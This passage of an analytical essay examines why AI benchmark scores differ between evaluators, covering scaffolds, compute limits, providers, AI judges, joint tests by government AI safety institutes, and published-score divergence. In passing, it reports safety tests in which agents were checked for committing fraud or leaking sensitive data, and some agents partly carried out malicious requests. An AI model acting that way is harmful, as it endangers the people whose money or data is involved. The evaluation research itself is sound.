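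Chemists have a similar problem with matrix mismatch, where a laboratory's results are too high for one food and too low for another. If a scaffold raised every model's score equally, evaluators could measure the increase once and subtract it. The Gemini scores suggest that evaluators would need a separate correction for each model, which they could find only by running that model with both scaffolds.

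### Computing resources

Even with the same scaffold, the computer a model works on can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company discovered this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

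Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The share of tasks that failed because of faults in the computing system fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources. The success rate did not change significantly over that range, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway.

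When the limits were raised beyond three times the recommendation, success rose by almost 4 points while system faults fell by only 1.6. The model was now solving tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. One task is to build a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing the standard data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Going from strict limits to none raised success by 6 points in total.

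Resources mattered less on SWE-bench, whose problems need less memory. In a test of 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service that runs the model, but did not measure this.

Anthropic notes that simple confidence intervals on such tests span 1 to 2 points, and that the effects of resources add to that. It therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. That threshold would cover moderate differences in resources, but it is much too small to cover differences in scaffold.

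Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since reduced this source of disagreement. Its maintainers used Anthropic's approach of running tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the score. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Similarly, small departures from the written conditions of a good chemical method should not change the result.

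The version of a benchmark is also a setting that can change a score. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, and that scores rose most on tasks that models had failed because of software drift, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code scaffold scored 12.1 points higher on 2.1 than on 2.0. Evaluators can now tell from version numbers whether a change means they must rerun the tasks or only regrade the old answers.

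Evaluators do not always complete the same tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties. Each model's score on all 500 could fall anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 (author's own calculation).

### The model's provider

The organiser of an interlaboratory study checks that every laboratory receives nearly the same material. AI evaluators rarely have that assurance. Every copy of an open model starts out identical, but many evaluators use it over the internet through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. To save money, providers may store the model's numbers less precisely. They may also cut off long answers or introduce bugs.

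Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some stopped the model at a lower length limit than they advertised. Providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators are under the most pressure to test a model just after its release, when such faults are most common.

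In its experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after several retries as a wrong answer. Under this rule, if a provider fails on 5% of questions, a true score of 77% drops to 73% (author's own calculation). Epoch AI does not use this rule for its published scores and normally resolves the errors first, so the experiment overstates the effect of failed requests on a careful evaluator's results. Other faults produce no error message. One provider ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three levels, and an evaluator who tested only the highest level would have seen no sign of the fault.

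The software interface an evaluator uses to send requests can have the same kind of effect. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, in which a model deals with simulated customers.

The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty provider, but it makes the evaluator's result less independent. Evaluators who look for faults only when they disagree with the developer will miss errors that produce the expected score. Physicists may have had the same problem when their measurements clustered around earlier values.

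### The grader

A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer, but marking many other tasks requires judgement. Evaluators often give that job to a second AI model, which reads the answer or the record of the tested model's actions and decides whether it passes.

In another part of the 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues compared such judges with people. Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools on tasks that tested whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human annotators judged the same records.

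One judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, some passed an agent that had started carrying out a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, but the human annotators failed it for partly complying. In Mandarin Chinese, though, both judges were stricter.

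A disagreement rate does not show how much a judge's errors change the score, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose out of 100 cases a judge passes 20 that a human would fail and fails 5 that a human would pass. They disagree on 25 cases, and the judge's pass rate is 15 points too high. By comparison, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the stronger agent's average pass rate of about 46% on 156 tasks (author's calculations).

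An evaluator who has checked a sample of the judge's decisions can correct the score. In the invented example, the evaluator would subtract 15 points, but a correction estimated from 100 cases has a standard error of 4.8 points (author's own calculation). The error bar should also include that uncertainty, as it would for a chemist's correction. Each language would need its own correction, since a judge that is lenient in one may be strict in another.

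Human grading is also an imperfect reference. In the exercise, annotators sometimes reached different conclusions about the same record, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. They also had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Two careful graders can disagree about that without either making a mistake, because they define safe behaviour differently.

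### Errors and different measurands

Setups can differ without either being wrong. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup uses the developer's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

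ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% on this benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the model reached that score only with the adapted setup, and describes a gap of about 30 points between setups for the same model.

The gap also varied in the previous version. The table uses scores for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. The author calculated the last column.

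| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, changed the standard score by up to 45 points and the adapted score by only about 3. Small differences in the table may be noise, because ARC Prize relies on a single run. The large differences show that no simple correction converts one score into the other. A metrologist who measures a steel rod at 23 °C can calculate its length at 20 °C, but evaluators have no comparable formula for a change of setup.

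OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in August, when the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI is concerned with how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it, and ARC Prize with how it compares with other models under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize now reports the two measurements separately.

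The same distinction applies to best achievable and typical performance. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know the best it can do with a good scaffold, ample resources and a skilled operator. A company choosing a model for customer service needs to know how it usually performs in the company's own software. Under the International Network's guidance, both aims are valid but call for different protocols.

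If the measurand is best achievable performance, most faults in a setup push the score down, so averaging the results of more evaluators would still give a figure that is too low. Averaging helps chemists whose errors go in both directions. Taking the highest score instead can give a figure that is too high. If five setups are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average (author's own calculation). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to choose their settings on one group of questions and take the final score from another.

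If the evaluator wants to measure typical performance, a better scaffold than customers have would make the score too high, though the same setup can be right for the other purpose. In Anthropic's experiment, some tasks crashed because of a momentary rise in memory use, which is an error whichever quantity the evaluator wants to measure. Other failures happened because the model had only a small computer, and those may be accurate results for users with small computers.

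The way evaluators combine repeated attempts also changes what the score measures. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, its average score on that task is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97% (author's calculation). The average matters to a customer who will ask only once, while the chance of at least one success matters to an attacker who can keep trying. In the joint exercise's easier set of hacking puzzles, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so the two ways of scoring would give very different results.

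An evaluator who reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 has not specified the setup, which can change the score by about 30 points. Metrologists would call this definitional uncertainty. More questions and more runs would shrink the published error bar but would not reduce this uncertainty.

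## How closely AI evaluators have agreed so far

Experiments that change one setting at a time show how far a score can move, but evaluators might choose similar settings and get similar scores. Measuring how much they disagree requires several evaluators to test the same model, and few have done so in a coordinated way. The closest thing to an interlaboratory study is a pilot from October and November 2024, in which the government AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta.

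### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran the pilot as a rehearsal for joint testing. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AISI, 2026). Experts from the three institutes met weekly and recorded their settings. They knew that models already did very well on some of the benchmarks they chose, but they wanted to learn about the testing process, not the model.

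The institutes used similar protocols on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. On SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about short passages, each institute wrote its own prompt.

| Institute | GSM8K, before debugging | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
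|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Standard deviation (author's own calculation) | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Before debugging, the GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about six times the stated errors of 0.5 and 0.6 (Singapore published no error). The institutes then shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to two causes. One was output parsing, in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. The other was the token limit, which caps how many words or parts of words the model may write. If the software misses the answer, or the limit cuts the model off before it gives one, a problem the model can solve counts as wrong. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 and the standard deviation fell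 to 0.9 points.

The remaining gap is between Britain and the other two institutes, whose scores are only 0.2 points apart. Britain did not use the same worked examples as the others, and this or some other difference in its setup may explain the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation than the stated errors suggest. Those errors match the usual formula for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions (author's own calculation), so they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. All three institutes used the same questions, so that uncertainty should contribute little to the gap.

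Disagreement also looks small when scores are near 100%. At first, Singapore counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong and the United States 3.6%, nearly a threefold difference. Even after debugging, Britain counted 5.2% as wrong.

Either standard deviation could be fair to quote. Under the IUPAC protocol for collaborative trials, an organiser asks a laboratory with a suspect value to look for a mistake, so correcting Singapore's score was legitimate. But someone who had only Singapore's result would have relied on 89.9, and without the other two scores Singapore would have had little reason to doubt it. This kind of debugging also finds mainly the faults that make a score stand out, so a fault that moved a score towards the others would probably have gone unnoticed.

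Both figures are very rough. With three participants, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it, which is 1.8 to 21 points before debugging and 0.5 to 5.5 points after (author's own calculation). The intervals overlap, so the best evidence that debugging helped is that the institutes found the causes of their disagreement.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points compared with stated errors of 0.3 and 0.4. Those errors explain less than 1% of the variance (author's own calculation). The institutes deliberately created this spread by writing different prompts, to see how much the prompt mattered. Britain and Singapore both gave the model basic instructions, Britain with no examples and Singapore with four. The United States gave no examples, but it spent extra time writing detailed instructions and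 had the model reason before answering.

The scoring rule may have made the prompt matter more. SQuAD uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave). If the reference answer is "1066" and the model writes "in 1066", precision is one half and recall is 1, so the answer scores 0.67. Telling a model to answer as briefly as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its understanding of the passage.

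The institutes differed on purpose, so the figure of 4.7 points does not estimate how much evaluators disagree by accident. But all three prompts were reasonable, and independent evaluators might have chosen any of them. The Network suggested reporting the distribution of scores across prompting strategies. An error bar based on that distribution would be more than ten times as wide as the ones the institutes reported.

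### The 2025 exercise

A second exercise followed in February 2025, according to UK AISI, and the Network published a third that July. The third was the Network's largest, but the participants mostly divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests, so it provides less evidence of how closely they agree. For the tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests in every language, and the other institutes translated the tasks and annotated the results.

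Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests. To check that their systems were consistent, they first used a common setup with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python and command-line programs. Each institute then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues analysed the results with a statistical model that has terms for the benchmark, the task, the AI model and the settings, but not for the institute. The analysis therefore cannot estimate how much the results depend on which institute ran the test, which would be the equivalent of the laboratory effect, but it does indicate which settings evaluators most need to match.

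| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | One model's average score fell by 39% on the easier benchmark; the other was much less sensitive |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | Added reasoning instructions or a worked example | No significant effect, though averages on the easier benchmark fell by 1 to 6 points |
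| Tools | Removed the Python or the command-line tool | No significant effect, though success declined slightly |

The finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a meaningful one. A drop of 5 or 6 points is larger than the standard deviation of the GSM8K scores before debugging. Two institutes that differed only in their prompts could have been that far apart, and the difference might still not have been statistically significant. Seah and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are wide.

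The token limit made no difference only because it was already generous. The researchers calculated scores for smaller limits by counting a success as a failure if it had used more tokens than the limit allowed. On both benchmarks, success rates were much lower at very low limits but rose little beyond about 1 million tokens. In the GSM8K pilot, by contrast, the limit was one of the two causes of disagreement. Evaluators may therefore not need identical limits, provided each sets one high enough.

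Comparing the institutes' results would not have revealed some of the faults in the cybersecurity tests, because evaluators who use the same faulty copy of a benchmark will get similar scores that are too low. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway.

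Institutes can report different numbers even from the same set of results. In an appendix on Farsi, Canada's institute gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's appendix on French gives it as 60%. The gap may come from how each institute treated the cases that annotators could not assess.

### The public record

Outside these exercises, the only way to compare evaluators is to collect the scores they have published. By June 2026, the database described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so nobody can calculate a reproducibility standard deviation for those pairs.

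Reuel and colleagues flagged a divergence when the highest and lowest scores reported by different parties were more than 5% of the scale apart, or 5 points on a percentage scale. They report divergence in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, but in 94 of the 181 metric groups (51.9%) with scores from more than one organisation.

The two rates have different denominators. About 900 pairs had more than one reporting party (author's own calculation). A metric group is narrower than a pair because its scores must share a scoring rule as well as a model and a benchmark. There were only 181 such groups, so at least 80% of the 900 pairs had no scores that the software could compare, and the 7.2% rate counts all of those pairs as not diverging. Among the pairs the software could compare, the rate must be roughly 40% or more (author's own calculations). Comparable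 scores are scarce partly because the software does not compare scores whose scoring rules have different names. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it keeps results labelled "COT correct" separate from results labelled "accuracy".

So 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores diverge, but it is also flawed. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for sampling error. Suppose two evaluators each run a 198-question test once with identical settings, and the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Randomness in the answers alone would put their scores more than 5 points apart about 22% of the time (author's own calculation). On a test with thousands of questions, this would almost never happen. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of organisations,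 even if each is equally accurate.

Some of the divergences may come from comparing results that don't measure the same thing. The software has to recognise different names for the same model or benchmark to group the results. When the researchers checked samples by hand, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two different benchmarks creates false divergences, while failing to match two names for the same benchmark hides real overlap.

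In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the 41-point gap may well come from testing different models. The disagreement about GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, is harder to dismiss. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

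Readers can seldom work out the cause of such a gap, because most results are published without all the basic settings. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the database, 96.5% were missing at least one, such as the temperature or the token limit. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairs for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. On average, the outside evaluators had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers had recorded none.

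The 181 groups are not a random sample either. Organisations tend to test famous models on popular benchmarks, and some may publish a score because it contradicts an earlier one. Large differences are therefore common in the published record, but the 51.9% figure does not measure how often two careful evaluators would disagree about the same model.

Agreement between published scores can be just as misleading, because a score that one organisation copies from another looks like a second, matching measurement. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 randomly chosen technical reports on open models and found only 8 in which the comparison models had been rerun under a single setup.

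### Developers and an outside evaluator

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers publish most scores for the leading models, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. Developers have an interest in high scores. To see whether they inflate their results, Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question science test, with its own. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had run on the test. The author calculated the last column.

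| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
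| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

No difference exceeds one standard error, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Applied to these differences, the formula for duplicates from the soil example, √(Σd²/2n), gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points for a single evaluator's score (author's own calculation). That is about half of Epoch AI's stated standard error, whereas chemists' results usually differ by more than their stated uncertainties.

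As in the GSM8K pilot, the stated error includes variation from the choice of questions, so Epoch AI's test could easily miss a small bias. For a single model's difference to be statistically significant, its developer would have had to overstate the score by 4 to 6 points.

Analyzing the models together can reveal smaller differences than comparing them one at a time. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 (author's own calculation). With Mistral included, the average difference falls to 0.7 points and could be due to chance. Developers may therefore get slightly higher scores on this benchmark, perhaps because they know best how to run their own models, but the difference is too small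 to matter for most purposes.

The agreement does not hold for every model, even on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot identify them, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature. The table omits this model because Epoch AI included only one model from each developer.

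Parsing can cause large gaps on this benchmark too. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so it scored Yi-34B-Chat at 15% on a test where guessing would earn 25%. An evaluator whose software accepted more formats would have reported a higher score from the same answers.

Other evidence is less favourable to developers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 work by Mai and Liang, who say that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report. It also says that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the version Meta released. In the GPQA comparison, Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points above Epoch AI's.

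Close agreement on GPQA-Diamond may not extend to agents, because multiple-choice questions leave an evaluator fairly little to decide, while agents' scores also depend on the scaffold. Agent benchmarks also get less outside scrutiny than safety benchmarks. In the Evaluation Cards database, only the developer had reported a result in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

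### Rerunning published tests

Two evaluators using the same benchmark can still run different tests if their software differs. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one software package and 48.8 with another (cited in Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*).

Evaluators can also report different results only because they define a measure differently. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and some programs calculate it per token and others per word. For Llama 2 7B on the same text, perplexity is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the model's total prediction error is identical. An evaluator who knows how many tokens and words the text contains can convert one figure into the other exactly.

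The researchers reran part of HELM, a large public collection of test results from Stanford University, to see how well results agree when the software and instructions stay the same. They tested three small open models on 14 benchmarks, 42 combinations in all, and compared the new scores with the originals question by question. This resembles a collaborative trial with two laboratories, except that the second knew the first one's results. Most of the scores they could compare matched.

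On one benchmark, the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The original and the rerun each used 1,000 pairs of listings, with the same recipe, random seed and identification numbers, but none of the pairs were the same. A newer version of a common data-processing package had ordered the rows differently before the random selection, which the researchers confirmed by running the recipe with both versions. An evaluator who matched the results by identification number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

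One model originally scored zero on a reasoning benchmark because all its answers were blank. Under the recipe, the software stopped at the first line break, and each answer began with one. In the rerun, the model produced text and got a low score. HELM had originally sent the questions to an outside provider, while the researchers ran the model on their own system, but nothing in the published result pointed to the provider.

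The third exception was due to randomness. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for all three models. The recipe used a temperature of 1, so some answers should change from run to run. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, two independent runs give the same score with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p were 4% for every question, the scores would match 92% of the time (author's calculation).

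These mismatches affect the overall score less, because gains and losses tend to cancel. If 8% of 1,000 answers changed at random in either direction, the two average scores would typically differ by about 0.9 points (author's own calculation). Two evaluators can therefore agree closely on a model's score while disagreeing about whether it can answer many of the questions.

Smaller differences remained on several other benchmarks, mostly for one model, Pythia-6.9B. The researchers suspect the software that runs the model, but the surviving records do not show whether the cause was that software, the numerical precision or the exact copy of the model.

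## What the laboratory findings predict for AI evaluators

Direct evidence of how much evaluators disagree is scarce, but the laboratory record suggests what to expect, through an argument with three premises:

1. A written protocol leaves choices open to the evaluator.
2. These choices change scores by more than the sampling of questions does.
3. Evaluators report mainly sampling error.

If all three premises are true, competent evaluators will disagree by more than their error bars. The same reasoning applies to chemistry, where laboratories following the same written method still have their own offsets and often leave them out of their stated uncertainties. But software differs from wet chemistry in important ways, so each premise needs evidence from AI evaluation.

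### Choices left open

Evaluators rarely run the code that came with GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question science test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, they usually rewrite the test for their own software, which means choosing a prompt and sampling settings.

AI evaluators also have to choose how to mark the answers. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares several packages that run the same benchmarks. If a model hedges in its answer to a GPQA question, two of three packages would mark it wrong. The third would probably mark it right, because it uses the probabilities the model gives to the answer choices and ignores the text. On a mathematics test, one package may accept 0.5 where the answer key has ½, and another may reject it.

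Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how much such differences can matter by running one small open model through three widely used packages with the same nominal settings and 300 questions per benchmark. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. On TruthfulQA, one package compared the probabilities of the full answers and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Neither method is a mistake, but they measure different quantities under the same name.

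Readers usually cannot find out which choices an evaluator made. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the agent results in their database recorded the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. This finding supports the first premise well, except where evaluators share complete code.

### Choices compared with sampling error

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper that uses "harness" to mean scaffold, collects striking cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. By the usual formula, a gap that large is statistically significant on any benchmark with more than about 220 tasks (author's own calculation).

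A position paper is likely to cite large differences, and broader experiments have found smaller ones. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Averaged over nine models, each scaffold raised or lowered the score by less than a point, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. For seven of the models, scores differed by at most 2.3 points across scaffolds. The largest difference was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

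Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with a common scaffold and with its own developer's scaffold. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, scores spanned 45 points across models and 8.7 points across scaffolds. They conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold, which is useful to someone choosing a model. The second premise, however, concerns the scaffold's effect relative to sampling error, and 8.7 points is about four times the largest standard error that the usual formula gives for 500 tasks (author's own calculation).

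*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that average effects are a poor guide to individual ones. The choice of scaffold explained only about 0.5% of the variance in safety scores. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark, in which a scaffold raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, explained 1.5%. Yet changing the scaffold moved one DeepSeek model's TruthfulQA score by 47.5 points.

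The second premise is therefore true for some combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold and false for others. If that pattern holds across evaluators, their disagreements should be heavy-tailed, like those among laboratories. Most pairs of scores would be close, and a few would be very far apart.

### What evaluators put in the error bar

The third premise is the safest, and many evaluators don't report even sampling error. Only 22.8% of the evaluation packages surveyed in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) support any estimate of uncertainty. Official guidance does not recommend that evaluators widen their error bars to account for their choice of settings.

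More runs with the same settings cannot fill this gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Error from variation between questions, prompt wordings and reruns shrinks as an evaluator averages over more of them. Error from a fixed choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method, shrinks only if the evaluator averages over other choices too. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting how sensitive the score is to the choice. The third premise would not apply to an evaluator who averaged thoroughly over these choices.

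### How the size of the benchmark matters

The conclusion does not hold for every benchmark, because adding questions shrinks the error bar but doesn't change the evaluator effect, the counterpart of the laboratory effect. Two evaluators who use the same questions also share most of the sampling error. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance on one code benchmark, depending on the model. The remaining 5% to 41% comes from reruns, and only that part of the variance can make two evaluators differ.

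The table assumes an evaluator effect with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that scores about 50%, and reruns that contribute a quarter of the sampling variance. All figures are the author's calculations.

| Questions | Stated standard error | Actual standard deviation between evaluators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
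| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The last column is roughly the Birge ratio an organiser would find. On a 200-question test, these evaluators would look perfectly consistent, because the shared error included in their error bars happens to be as large as the error they leave out. This may help explain why developers' GPQA-Diamond scores agreed so well with Epoch AI's, although the differences were also small in absolute terms. On a 10,000-question test, the same evaluators would disagree by six times their stated error.

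### Shared code and joint debugging

Evaluators who run the same code on the same copy of a model have few choices left, so their scores should differ by little more than one evaluator's scores would between reruns. When researchers reran part of Stanford's HELM collection this way, most comparable scores matched.

Evaluators who each write their own code from the same description should agree less. The three packages that Li and colleagues compared fit this prediction. With 300 questions, the usual formula allows a difference of about 8 points between two independent scores (author's own calculation). The actual differences were nearly three times as large.

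Separate implementations can be made to agree, but it takes a lot of work. Shi and colleagues rewrote more than 80 benchmarks for a common system. They tested each new version by running it and the original with the same agent, model and settings. An automated reviewer, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also checked each new version, and together they left more than 10,000 comments.

Shared calibration removed about 70% of the variance in diabetes laboratories' HbA1c results, and joint debugging should help AI evaluators in the same way. In the 2024 pilot, debugging removed about 93% of the variance in the institutes' GSM8K scores (author's own calculation), but this figure is very uncertain because only three institutes took part.

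Debugging will probably have a less lasting benefit than calibration. A manufacturer that aligns an analyser with the reference laboratories corrects every later blood test on it. Evaluators who fix a parsing error in one benchmark correct only that benchmark, and the next one may have a different fault. Debugging also doesn't remove differences that come from evaluators' deliberate choices, such as using a scaffold designed to maximise a model's performance.

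### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models should be more reliable when the same evaluator tests both, because a steady evaluator effect cancels. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for the evaluator effect and 1 point for repeatability. If one evaluator tests both models, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points. If a different evaluator tests each model, it is √(3² + 1² + 3² + 1²), or 4.5 points. One evaluator could reliably detect a lead of 3 points, while two evaluators would need a lead of about 9 (author's own calculations).

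This advantage depends on the setup affecting both models equally. If a scaffold suits one model better than another, part of the evaluator effect is an interaction between setup and model, and that part does not cancel. In the table, the total evaluator effect stays at 3 points, and only the share of its variance due to interaction changes (author's own calculations).

| Interaction's share of the variance | Standard deviation, one evaluator | Standard deviation, two evaluators |
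|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Half | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| All | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Even an interaction share of a quarter raises the standard deviation of the single evaluator's comparison by about 80%. The evaluator would not notice, because reruns with the same scaffold would still agree to within about a point.

Some experiments suggest that interactions between model and test setup are large. Li and colleagues tested three small open models on five benchmarks under many combinations of prompt, temperature, worked examples and scoring. On every benchmark, changing the setup alone could reverse the order of two models. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared under at least one setup. These were compressed models of similar size, so their rankings were probably easier to reverse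 than those of models far apart in ability.

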